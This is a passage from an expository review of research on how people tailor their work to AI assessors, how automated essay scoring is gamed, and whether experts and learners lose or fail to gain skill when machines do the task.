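This result is useful evidence against the idea that feedback always obscures the truth. But the ranking is correct because β is the same for every video. Hardt also works out the case where β varies. If it were 2 for one video and 1 for another of equal quality, the site would end up predicting twice the watch time for the first. The result also requires that quality not change in response to the predictions. That holds for a video once someone has uploaded it, but a student may change how she writes to suit the program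 that will mark her work.

### Applicants who think a machine is judging them

The best evidence that people adapt comes from hiring and admissions. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants, most of whom learned that either an AI or a person would assess them. The researchers then measured how analytical or intuitive the participants claimed to be.

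In one experiment, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college. Those with an AI assessor rated their approach to tasks as more analytical than those with a human assessor did (6.00 against 5.59 on a seven-point scale) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82). Nobody had told them what the assessor wanted, but they assumed that an AI would favour analytical qualities more than a human would (5.79 against 4.19).

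In another experiment, some people described themselves without expecting to be assessed. They averaged 5.42, compared with 5.60 for those who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for those who expected an AI. So people adjust their answers for human assessors too, but by less than half as much as for an AI.

Goergen and colleagues also studied real applicants. They advertised for an event planner on Upwork, a site for freelancers, with one version of the job saying that an AI would assess applications and another saying that a person would. Among 278 applicants, those facing the AI described themselves as more analytical (4.41 against 4.02). The difference only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers couldn't guarantee random assignment. They also surveyed 1,421 applicants who had played recruitment games made by the company Equalture. Those who more strongly suspected that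 an algorithm was assessing them reported adjusting their behaviour more, but the correlation was only 0.12, so suspicion accounts for between 1% and 2% of the variation in reported adjustment.

The experiments are more convincing than the field data, and the follow-ups support the proposed explanation. The effect disappeared when participants had to write down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong. When they instead had to write down why the algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition, the effect reversed, and they presented themselves as slightly less analytical than people facing a human.

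In a further experiment, some participants learned that an AI would handle the first stages and a person would make the final decision. They presented themselves as more analytical than people assessed only by a human, but less so than people assessed only by an AI. A manager who makes the final decision is therefore choosing among applicants who have already adjusted their self-presentation to suit the AI. Laws in the European Union, Illinois and New York City now require organisations to disclose AI assessment, so more applicants will know about it and can adjust to it.

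None of this shows that anyone became more analytical, or that a firm hired different people. Goergen and colleagues calculate that if an employer accepted only candidates who rated themselves above 6, 27% of their participants would be accepted with an AI assessor but not with a human one. They got that figure by applying a cut-off to questionnaire answers, and few employers hire people based on self-ratings. Harvard Business Review's *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior* (2025) adds that candidates may come to look more alike. That is possible, but a shift in the average doesn't establish it, because everyone could shift by the same amount and remain just as varied.

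Online workers also changed how they wrote when they expected an AI to judge them. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, paid 208 of them to write captions for 20 photographs, with a $1 bonus for each caption that ranked in the top 30%. Half expected ChatGPT to judge them and half expected a person, on the same three criteria (interesting, effortful and accurate). Those who expected ChatGPT wrote more (251 characters on average, compared with 229) in less time (85 seconds, compared with 94). Among captions of equal length, theirs were worse by 12% to 21% of a standard deviation, whether PhD students or an AI graded them. They were also about twice as likely to use outside help such as pasted text, but this didn't explain the lower quality, because captions written with help tended to be better.

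Nobody told these workers to write more or take less care. They seem to have guessed that a machine would reward length. The effect isn't limited to online workers earning bonuses. Almog and colleagues also cite earlier research which found that professional tennis umpires made different kinds of mistakes once an automated system began checking their calls.

### Essays written for a machine

Automated essay scoring shows the same process over a longer period and in real examinations. Ellis Page, who developed it in the 1960s, admitted that a computer couldn't measure whether a student chose words well. But it could measure the proportion of uncommon words, which good writers tend to use more of. He proposed using a collection of such stand-ins to predict the marks human readers would give.

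E-rater, the scoring program of Educational Testing Service (ETS), works in much the same way. It measures features such as grammatical errors, sentence variety, and word length and rarity, then combines them in a weighted sum fitted to human marks. The essay's content counts for little. Barkaoui and Woodworth cite a finding that content accounted for between 1% and 6% of the variation in scores from Criterion, the classroom system that uses e-rater.

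Les Perelman, a writing specialist at MIT, set out to show that a student could supply the stand-ins without the writing. He and three undergraduates built BABEL, a program that turns up to three keywords into several hundred words of grammatical-looking nonsense, such as "student is both inquisitive and tranquil". Perelman (2020) reports in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that he submitted the results to the practice website for the GRE, an American test for entry to graduate school. Of 38 essays, 16 got the top score of 6, and 14 of those were between 950 and 999 words long. According to *BABEL Generator*, Perelman's web page listing the scores, e-rater gave one other essay a zero, with a note that it was too long to score accurately.

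*Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) describes ETS's response, a detector that separated BABEL's essays from genuine ones without error. It flagged only 76 of 434,656 real responses, and human experts had already judged all 76 unscorable or given them the lowest mark. In high-stakes tests, such a flag typically sends the essay to a human reader.

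This is an excellent answer to BABEL, but both sides agree that examinees can't use BABEL during the test. Perelman worries about what students can learn beforehand, such as a list of long words and a habit of padding. The evidence on these is mixed. Cahill and colleagues cite an experiment in which replacing up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms left between 80% and 90% of the scores unchanged. Perelman thinks 5% is too small a change for a good test. *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat! Interpreting Automatic Essay Scoring Mechanism* (2020) examined two scoring programs that use neural networks and found that one marked essays down for rare words such as "legerdemain". The two programs still gave a BABEL essay 22 and 18 out of 30.

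There is better evidence that real candidates have found ways to raise their e-rater scores. ETS researchers found that e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher, on average, than human readers did. They suggested that one reason might be that coaching schools there have students memorise large chunks of text, which a human reader may recognise as slightly off topic but e-rater scores highly as fluent prose. Perelman suggests another reason, that e-rater misses more than half of mistakes with "a" and "the", and both could be true. E-rater also scored African American candidates lower than human readers did, so the choice of features affects even people who don't try to game it.

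Language models have since made fluent prose easy to produce. *AI-generated Essays* (2024) found that e-rater tended to score AI-written essays higher than human raters did, because the language was nearly impeccable while the meaning was shallow. E-rater's weights came from human essays, in which good grammar and good thinking tend to go together. As ETS points out, the problem mainly concerns unsupervised writing, since a supervised test can keep such tools out. But most student writing is unsupervised.

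### Whether teaching and management follow

Perelman argues that if machines mark important examinations, teachers will have to make students memorise word lists and inflate their prose, when they should be teaching them to communicate with readers. He supports this prediction with research on teaching to the test in general. The prediction is plausible, but testing whether automated marking adds to the ordinary pressure of examinations would require comparing teaching before and after a school system adopted it, or between systems that did and didn't.

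One of Perelman's own examples is a reason for caution, because the students in it were writing to a formula for human readers. In 1983 a professor described a batch of placement essays at Brooklyn College in which the students had joined their paragraphs with the same adverbs in the same order: "however", "accordingly", "therefore". Somebody had clearly coached them, though Perelman says that the human readers, unlike a computer, noticed the pattern.

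Private coaching is the best-supported part of step 5. Test-preparation schools exist, and Goergen and colleagues cite reports of job-seekers taking classes on how to get past AI hiring filters. Both kinds of business charge clients to help them adapt to the machine. But these businesses are not the institutions that use the machines, and the hiring experiments don't show that any firm has changed what it trains its managers to look for.

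Institutions can also refuse to change. Australia planned to introduce automated marking of writing in its national school tests by 2020, but postponed it indefinitely after public criticism.

The Dreyfuses warned about classroom computers and management science in *Mind over Machine*, before most schools or firms had much experience of either. On their five-stage account of skill, a computer that drills rules can help a beginner, but a school that never moves pupils beyond such drills will keep them from advancing past competence. In their later essay, they warned that children taught this way would become "human logic machines". They objected to management science on similar grounds. Experts, they wrote, have no special skill at assessing the isolated parts of a decision, so a manager who must put a figure on each part loses the advantage his experience gave him.

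Whether this has happened in schools or firms is an empirical question, but the Dreyfuses answered it from their theory of skill. *From judgment to calculation* (Gill, 2019) makes the equally sweeping claim that calculative practices shape how a field produces its expertise, and that institutions absorb the result into how they govern themselves. It gives no measurements either, but it retells a story that shows how the change might begin. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist using simple tricks with the patient's own words. He expected it to reveal how limited computers were. Some psychoanalysts were instead enthusiastic about a system that might handle several hundred patients an hour, and they described the therapist as an information processor applying decision rules. The profession didn't reorganise itself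 around ELIZA, but some of its members had redefined their work to fit the program before it could do that work.

Almog and colleagues spent $11.67 to have an AI grade all their captions, plus a day writing and running code. Three graduate students took 54 hours each and cost $6,480. That difference gives firms a strong incentive to change their assessments to whatever form an AI can grade. This makes institutional change likely, but doesn't show that it has happened.

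### The case for standard records

Dariusz Jemielniak, a management scholar, has argued that AI systematically erodes the rationality of organisations. According to *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique*, a reply by his colleague Aleksandra Przegalinska, he argues that organisations pursue a measurable stand-in instead of their real goal, strip cases of their context and defer to the machine. They also stop exercising what he calls reflexive judgement, the capacity to ask whether they have framed the problem correctly. Przegalinska regards his claim about this capacity as his most ambitious. His idea of genuine rationality is close to the Dreyfuses' idea of expertise, with an awareness of values added.

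Przegalinska accepts that all of these problems are real. Her main complaint is that he compares actual machines with ideal people. Organisations were failing to question their assumptions long before AI. She cites Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* disaster, in which the routines of a human bureaucracy kept people from recognising that something was going wrong. Human managers also follow rigid procedures, chase targets and overrule experts for political reasons. If so, a firm that adopts AI may be swapping one kind of narrowness for another, and whether it ends up worse off depends on the firm.

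She also argues in favour of formal systems because they make decisions visible and comparable. Suppose 40 caseworkers in a welfare office each decide claims by talking to the family and using their own judgement. Two families in the same position may get different answers because one met a more generous caseworker, and nobody will know. If the office records the same 12 facts about every family, an auditor can find the discrepancy in an afternoon. This is a large benefit, especially for people whom discretion has treated badly, though those it has usually treated well can easily overlook it.

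But the auditor can only compare the families on the 12 facts. If one mother had just left a violent husband and the form has no box for that, the two cases look identical, and the caseworker who treated them differently for that reason looks arbitrary. She may learn to treat such cases the same. Przegalinska says there are documented cases in which algorithms made an organisation better at questioning itself, but she doesn't describe one. The work she cites makes a slightly different argument, that formal systems make decisions easier to challenge.

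Jemielniak and Przegalinska both discuss an American health-care algorithm that allocated extra care by predicting what patients would cost. Its designers used spending as a stand-in for need because the records showed spending but not need. Spending also differed by race for reasons unrelated to need, which made the predictions misleading. Jemielniak counts this against AI, while Przegalinska treats it as a reason to choose better stand-ins and check them for bias. Her remedy is sensible, provided somebody in the organisation still has an independent idea of what need looks like. In step 5, the pursuit of a stand-in becomes an institutional norm, and she leaves the question of which rules would best prevent this to future research.

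Language models weaken the process at its first step, because an institution that uses one doesn't have to fit everything into boxes on a form. A university can have a model read applicants' letters, and a welfare office can let caseworkers write down whatever they think is relevant, such as a violent husband. This removes a good part of the old pressure to make work countable. Much of what the Dreyfuses wrote about isolated facts also doesn't apply to a system that takes in whole pages of prose.

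People still have an incentive to tailor their writing to a computer that can read free text. The caption writers changed what they wrote even though their judge could read free text and look at the pictures. If applicants come to believe that AI responds to warmth, the experiment in which the effect reversed suggests that they will start presenting themselves as warm.

The caption experiment also contains a small example of people rearranging work around a machine. When Almog and colleagues first asked ChatGPT to grade a caption on all three criteria at once, it sometimes gave identical grades with the same justification for each. They solved this by splitting the task into three separate prompts with detailed steps, and they gave the human graders the same instructions because they needed comparable grades.

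## How practising experts lose skill when a machine takes over the task

The caption writers and job applicants changed their work because they expected a machine to judge it. Experts who work with a machine for months may also become worse at doing the job without it. Before 2025, researchers had hardly ever compared doctors' unassisted performance before and after they began using AI. That year, a study of colonoscopy in Poland found a clear drop. Studies in Japan and Norway found no drop.

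### Practice, attention and responsibility

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel and then slowly withdraws it, looking for small growths on the wall and removing any that might become cancerous. An AI program can analyse the camera's video and draw a box around anything that looks like a growth.

Suppose a doctor has spent a year using a program that marks growths for her, and it breaks down. She may now find fewer growths than she used to because she is out of practice. Each time the program marked a growth before she noticed it, she lost a chance to find it herself. *Ontological deskilling*, a paper on clinical expertise, describes a family of accounts in which skills weaken because doctors have fewer chances to repeat and correct them.

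She may also have stopped looking as hard. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites an eye-tracking experiment in which viewers' eyes travelled a shorter distance across colonoscopy videos when a detection program was running. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a similar experiment with ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. When the AI had missed a cancer, the typical reader caught 71% of the cancers without the AI and 39% with it. Both experiments show that attention lapses while the program is running, but not whether the lapse persists once it is gone.

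Finally, the doctor may feel less responsible for what she misses. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist at Brunel University, makes a related point in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, a collection of comments on the Polish study. An expert who overrules an AI may have to defend the decision if it turns out badly, so agreeing can seem less risky. This is plausible but hard to test, because a doctor who feels less responsible will probably also look less hard, which makes her difficult to distinguish from one who is merely inattentive.

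These routes should work at different speeds. Skill ought to fade over months or years of disuse, and people would have to practise to get it back. Attention can lapse within a week and return the day after someone complains. A patient whose growth the doctor overlooks is equally badly off either way, but a doctor whose attention has lapsed still has the skill to find it.

### Bainbridge's ironies

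The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem created by losing skills through disuse in her paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about the operators of automated industrial plants. She observed that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the automatic controller and take over when it fails.

Operators who take over from an automatic controller need a skill they no longer use. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new level of output smoothly, with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots, corrects too far and overshoots again. Operators who used to do this well but have spent years watching a controller do it may have become inexperienced again. If they take over only when something has gone wrong with the plant, the usual adjustments probably won't work, so they need more skill than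 they did when they ran the plant by hand, and they have had less practice. If the controller fails once every two years, they get to practise only once every two years, during an emergency.

Monitoring the machine is also difficult. Bainbridge cited research on vigilance which found that even highly motivated people can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The task is also odd, because the company installed the controller to do the job better than the operator, then asks him to judge whether it is doing the job properly. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

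Bainbridge's argument is strongest where a machine does the entire task and fails on the hard cases. Medicine often differs on both points. An endoscopist with an AI program still handles the instrument and looks at the screen. The program may also fail for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the case. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist at the University of Hertfordshire, gave the Science Media Centre the example of a cyber-attack. The doctor would then see her usual mix of patients, which is less frightening than the emergency Bainbridge describes, but she would have no help with any of them.

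### The fall in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. At the end of 2021, the centres introduced an AI detection program as part of a trial, in which it switched on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others. The researchers used existing records to compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the program was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

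They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Endoscopists with higher rates prevent more cancers. The rate dropped from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later 648 patients. If AI caused the whole drop, about 39 people went home with a growth that the same doctors would have caught that autumn.

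The researchers also calculated an odds ratio. The odds of finding an adenoma are the number of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds one divided by the number in which she doesn't. After they adjusted for the patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds in the later period were 0.69 times the earlier odds (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

The missing growths seem to have been mostly small. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after. Shazia Siddique, a gastroenterologist interviewed for UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, finds this reassuring, since cancers and large growths are easier to see. It is somewhat reassuring, but with 14 cancers, the study couldn't have detected even a fairly large change in how many the doctors missed.

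Lack of practice is a poor explanation for the fall. The doctors still did 648 colonoscopies without AI in the later period, less than a fifth fewer than in the earlier one, and it's hard to believe that such a drop would make people with decades of experience forget what an adenoma looks like. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, asked in the Science Media Centre's collection whether a true loss of skill could happen in three months, or whether the doctors had only changed their habits.

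If AI caused the decline, it probably did so by making doctors less attentive or less responsible. Budzyń and colleagues likewise assume that people who rely on such a system become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without it. Journalists have since repeated that phrase, but the researchers measured none of these things. They also had no data on how long each doctor spent looking while withdrawing the camera, which would have been the obvious place to find a loss of care.

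### Whether AI caused the fall

The most serious doubt about the study concerns the patients. The study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, which rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Osmani suggested that the heavier workload might have left the doctors rushed or tired. However, the number rose mainly because Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The doctors may therefore have been doing about as many colonoscopies as before, with diagnostic patients in place of the screening ones.

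This makes tiredness a weaker explanation, but people from a waiting list may have fewer growths to find. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. The reason for the colonoscopy might have mattered more, but it was missing from the records for 37% of patients.

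When the doctors used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients (186 of 734). This is also below the 28.4% they had achieved before the program arrived, although the difference could be chance. If the later patients simply had fewer adenomas, rates would fall both with the program and without it, and both did fall. Deskilling could also explain these numbers, but only if the doctors had become careless enough to cancel out any help the program gave them.

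Budzyń and colleagues go further and use these figures to question the gains in detection that randomised trials usually find with AI. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials, with more than 36,000 patients, in which the detection rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. If the doctors in the comparison groups had been using AI on their other patients, some of that gap might come from their doing worse without it. Zhou replies, rightly, that someone would have to check whether the doctors in those trials had used AI before. Until someone does, the suggestion is only a reason to read the trials carefully.

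The five women in the Polish study account for about two-thirds of the missing detections. Their detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate among the 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be chance. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, also had the largest fall. Siddique concluded that the best performers are at the greatest risk of deskilling, but Budzyń and colleagues mention another possibility, regression to the mean. A centre that finds adenomas in 40% of its patients one autumn has probably had some luck in which patients it saw, and its rate will tend to fall in the winter regardless of its equipment.

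The journal later printed several letters about the study, with a reply. In one that shares the study's title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that the doctors may have shifted their skill to other tasks. If a program reliably spots growths, an endoscopist can spend less effort looking for them and more on exposing the whole surface of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. The Polish study doesn't support the letter's claim that this is already happening, because nobody measured whether the doctors had got better at anything else. A doctor who has shifted her attention to other tasks should also shift it back when the program is off.

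In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry about sessile serrated lesions, growths that the study left out of its detection rate. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agree in their reply that deskilling might be worse for these, since spotting them takes more mental effort. They also call their study hypothesis-generating and say the field has yet to establish whether the effect is real. Their caution fits the evidence better than most of the headlines do.

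### No fall in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), the Norwegian study, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies at three clinics. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. The researchers planned this comparison in advance, whereas the Polish study, which Yuichi Mori also co-wrote, used old records.

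The researchers measured how often doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more during a colonoscopy. A polyp is any growth on the bowel wall, whether or not a laboratory would classify it as an adenoma. Among the six experienced endoscopists, each with more than 1,000 colonoscopies behind them, the rate was 28.3% before AI (304 of 1,075), 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards (284 of 1,045). The odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). Three of the six had a higher rate after AI than before, and three had a lower rate.

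The other seven had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. Their rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% while they used AI and was 36.3% after they stopped using it. Most of the remaining gain disappears after adjusting for which doctors did the colonoscopies (odds ratio 1.03, 0.79 to 1.34), because the three who had started with the lowest rates did far fewer in the last phase.

This group is in one way the more interesting test, because the program clearly helped them and they could have come to depend on it. Their performance didn't fall below where it had started. But the three who had started lowest did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase. An average of about 17 months also passed between the first and last phases, and a fairly new endoscopist would normally improve in that time, which could hide a loss of skill.

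### Why the two studies may differ

Pedersen and colleagues point to the timing and suggest that the effect may exist but fade once the program is gone. The Polish doctors had the program on some days and not on others, and the researchers measured the days without it. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, and in the experienced group the average colonoscopy in the last phase took place about four months after the average one with AI. If the program makes doctors look less hard only while they have it, the Polish study would show a fall and the Norwegian study would not.

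The choice of measure could matter just as much. In Poland the number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy didn't fall, so the missed growths were probably small, and many may have been under 5 mm. The Norwegian measure ignores growths under 5 mm, so a doctor who missed all of them would still get the same score.

It's also doubtful whether the experienced Norwegians relied on the program, since they found no more polyps with it than without. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked it, and some endoscopists found its sound signal disturbing. If they ignored the program, they couldn't have become dependent on it. But they did about 181 colonoscopies each with AI, compared with about 39 for each Polish doctor in the counted period. If exposure alone reduced skill, the Norwegians should have lost more than the Poles.

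The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks. The lower end of the Norwegian interval, an odds ratio of 0.76, would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. If both studies had measured the same thing, a gap as wide as the one between their odds ratios, 0.69 and 0.93, would occur by chance about 7 times in 100. The Norwegian study therefore shows that a large lasting loss among experienced endoscopists is unlikely, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

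### Three years in Japan

A Japanese study is evidence against the explanation based on timing. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura, Kudo and colleagues followed one hospital from 2021 to 2023. The hospital had installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, so its doctors worked both with and without it, much as doctors in Poland did. The researchers matched each patient examined with AI to a similar patient examined without it, which gave them 4,712 colonoscopies. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists performed them. Detection without AI didn't decline over the three years. Doctors who started with a detection rate of 25% or more kept improving even in the rooms without AI, while the rest stayed about the same.

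If having AI on other days were enough to make doctors careless, the decline should have appeared here too. But the study covered a single hospital, and some of the researchers had helped develop the program, as the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* acknowledges. The editorial also mistakenly says that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced endoscopists; all 19 were veterans. Pedersen and colleagues add that three years is long enough for people to improve for other reasons. A doctor who gained four points from experience but lost three to inattention would still appear to be learning, only slowly.

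*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the journal, identifies a more worrying pattern in the same data. Doctors found more large adenomas in the rooms without AI, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. The letter suggests that the program distracts endoscopists with trivial growths. The differences are too large to be chance. However, invasive cancers are among the easier things to see in a bowel, and endoscopists would have to be extremely distracted to miss half of them. The hospital didn't assign patients to rooms at random, so perhaps more of the sicker ones ended up in the rooms without AI, and the pairing failed to correct for this.

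Together, the colonoscopy studies suggest that experts may look less carefully on days without AI, but give little reason to think the experts have lost an ability. Sánchez is similarly cautious about the Polish result, which he grades as a "signal", his term for a finding that rests on one study or on a design open to other explanations. His search found no other direct evidence, so his assessment does not include the Norwegian and Japanese results, which further weaken the case for lost skill.

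### Accountants who forgot their routine work

The endoscopists never went long without doing colonoscopies unaided by AI. By contrast, a group of accountants studied by Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher at the Hanken School of Economics in Helsinki, had used an automated accounting system continuously for more than a decade, according to Scientific American. The system was ordinary software with no AI. By the time the firm took it away, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

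The software managed fixed assets, such as equipment that a company owns and has to write down in value each year. The rules for this work are in textbooks, and an accountant could write them out for a programmer, which the Dreyfuses' experts could not do with their own knowledge. The accountants lost the skill anyway. Evidently, people can lose even knowledge that is easy to put into rules if they don't use it, although it should be easier to relearn.

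In a later account of the case, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), Rinta-Kahila and colleagues argue that relying on the software made people complacent, so they paid less attention to what it was doing, which made them rely on it more. They add that staff and managers can both fail to notice such a loss of skill. As long as the software ran, the accounts came out right, and nobody had reason to try the calculation by hand.

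This is a more direct example of deskilling than the Polish study, because people could no longer perform some tasks, whereas the Polish study found a drop of a few percentage points in a detection rate. But the evidence comes from one firm, and Rinta-Kahila and colleagues had no test scores from before the software arrived, so they couldn't say how much skill each person had lost. Over ten years, some staff would also have joined who had never done the work by hand, so they could not have lost the skill.

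### What airline pilots keep and what they lose

Airline pilots fall between the endoscopists and the accountants, because they hand most of a flight over to automation but usually still fly some of it themselves. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly routine and abnormal situations in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The researchers graded the pilots' flying and asked them at intervals what they were thinking about.

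The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that goes with flying by hand. Without the map display, they made more frequent and more serious mistakes in tracking the aircraft's position, working out the next navigational step and recognising instrument failures.

A likely reason for the difference is that moving the controls and scanning the dials are well-worn habits, which people tend to keep for a long time. A pilot has to keep track of the flight afresh each time, and the automation does this for him. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse at these thinking tasks, which suggests that supervising a machine can preserve some skills if the supervisor mentally follows what it is doing. But pilots who were worse at navigation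 to begin with may have found it duller and let their minds wander. The study had only 16 pilots and no record of how each had performed before he began using automation, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

Manual skill can also decline. The Polish team's reply to the letters cites *Flying the Needles* by Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) as evidence that automation has diminished manual skill in aviation. They had airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator, and those with less practice, such as long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, flew it less precisely. The two studies are compatible if manual skill declines slowly from a high level, so that a pilot out of practice is still adequate but less skilled than a colleague who lands every day.

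The distinction between manual and mental skill fits colonoscopy rather well. The Polish endoscopists steered the instrument themselves on every patient, with or without AI, and failed to complete only 12 of 1,443 colonoscopies. If they lost any skill, it was some of their ability to spot polyps, which was the part of the task the program helped with.

This also makes Bainbridge's point more specific. Pilots taking over from a failing autopilot need to know where the aircraft is and what has broken before their skill with the controls is any use. If Casner and colleagues are right, pilots are more likely to have lost the ability to work these things out than their skill with the controls. An airline that tests only whether its pilots can land by hand would not detect that loss.

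### Worry and measured loss

There is little evidence from outside these fields. In July and August 2026, Sánchez searched four databases for studies of how AI affects physicians' diagnoses. He looked for any that measured how physicians performed without AI after they had used it, and found only the Polish study. He missed at least two others, so he may also have missed studies of deskilling in radiology or pathology. But if they exist, they have attracted little notice, even though almost every discussion of deskilling mentions these two specialties.

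Surveys of what professionals fear are easier to find. They include the American one in which 77% of physicians worried about losing skills, and *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, an international survey of specialists who examine and treat the lungs with instruments. Both record how people perceive the risk. A doctor would give the same answer whether she worried because she had noticed her own skills slipping or because she had read about the Polish study.

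A lack of worry would be equally uninformative, because people judge their own skill partly by how their work turns out, and with a good machine it usually turns out well. Before they had to manage fixed assets themselves, the accountants could have sincerely told a survey that they knew how.

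## How beginners fail to acquire skill when a machine does the work

The accountants had once known how to manage fixed assets, so when the software went away their firm could see that they had lost the skill. A trainee who has always had such software never developed it, so her unassisted performance shows no decline. She may produce accurate accounts for five years and still be unable to work out by hand how much value a delivery van has lost.

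A beginner can easily get a good result without learning from it. Suppose a pupil has to work out 5/6 − 1/3. If she does it herself, she has to turn 1/3 into 2/6, subtract to get 3/6 and simplify that to 1/2. She may instead subtract the tops and the bottoms separately and get 4/3, which is more than 5/6. Finding out why that can't be right will probably help her with the next problem. A pupil who types the question into a chatbot hands in 1/2 without doing any of this, and a teacher who marks only the answers can't tell which pupil did the work herself.

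Help doesn't always get in the way of learning. A pupil who reads a worked solution and then tries a similar problem may learn faster than one who stays stuck. Help seems to work when she still does the step she needs to learn and finds out whether she got it right.

Never-skilling is also harder to notice than deskilling. A hospital can compare an experienced doctor with her own earlier results, but a trainee has none, so she must be compared with similar people who learned without the machine. Such people are easy to find when the machine is new, but ten years later there may be none. If a trainee struggles when the machine is down, her supervisor may attribute it to inexperience. Experiments provide this comparison by randomly assigning people to learn with or without AI.

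### Programmers learning a new library

For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) paid 52 programmers $150 each to learn Trio, a Python library that helps a program do several things at once. None of them had used it. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs, such as a timer that kept printing the seconds while the rest of the program ran. Everyone could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution if asked. Then everyone took a quiz without AI.

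According to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, the programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17, but still large. The assistant didn't clearly save time. Programmers with it took about 23 minutes and the others about 25, a difference that could be chance.

The gap was widest on questions about finding mistakes in code, probably because the programmers without AI had made more mistakes. They typically ran into three errors, compared with one for the programmers with AI. Some of the errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, such as forgetting to make the program wait for a task to finish. To fix an error like that, a programmer had to learn an idea that came up in the quiz.

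Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of people using the assistant and sorted 24 of them into six groups. Twelve people relied heavily on it, and their groups' average scores ranged from 24% to 39%. Four of these had the assistant write everything, and they finished fastest. Another four kept asking it to find or fix their errors, and they took the longest and got the lowest scores. The other twelve asked for explanations or asked only about concepts, and their groups' average scores ranged from 65% to 86%. So about half of the people with AI did roughly as well as those without it.

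Anthropic says that the analysis doesn't establish that the way people used AI caused the difference in scores, so it doesn't show that people can avoid the harm by asking better questions. The programmers chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked why a piece of code works might have learned more anyway. The best score, 86%, belongs to a group of two people.

Anthropic also describes the participants as "mostly junior", which is doubtful, since 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years and only four for three years or less. They were new to Trio but not to programming. The programmers without AI did better at every level of experience, so experience doesn't seem to protect people who use AI while learning something new. But a real novice has to learn far more than one library, and we can't tell from this experiment how AI affects that learning.

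The programmers with AI were partly aware that they had learned less. They rated their learning lower than the others rated theirs, and some wrote that they had been lazy or wished they had paid more attention. But they wrote this just after a quiz had shown them what they didn't know, and programmers usually don't get a quiz like that at work.

The session took about an hour, and the quiz came straight after the task. A programmer who needed Trio for her job might read up on it the following week and catch up, or she might keep delegating and fall further behind. Shen and Tamkin told people to work as fast as they could, which is a reason to let the assistant do the work, although plenty of employers give the same instruction.

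### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people also stop trying. The researchers recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments and analysed the results of 1,058.

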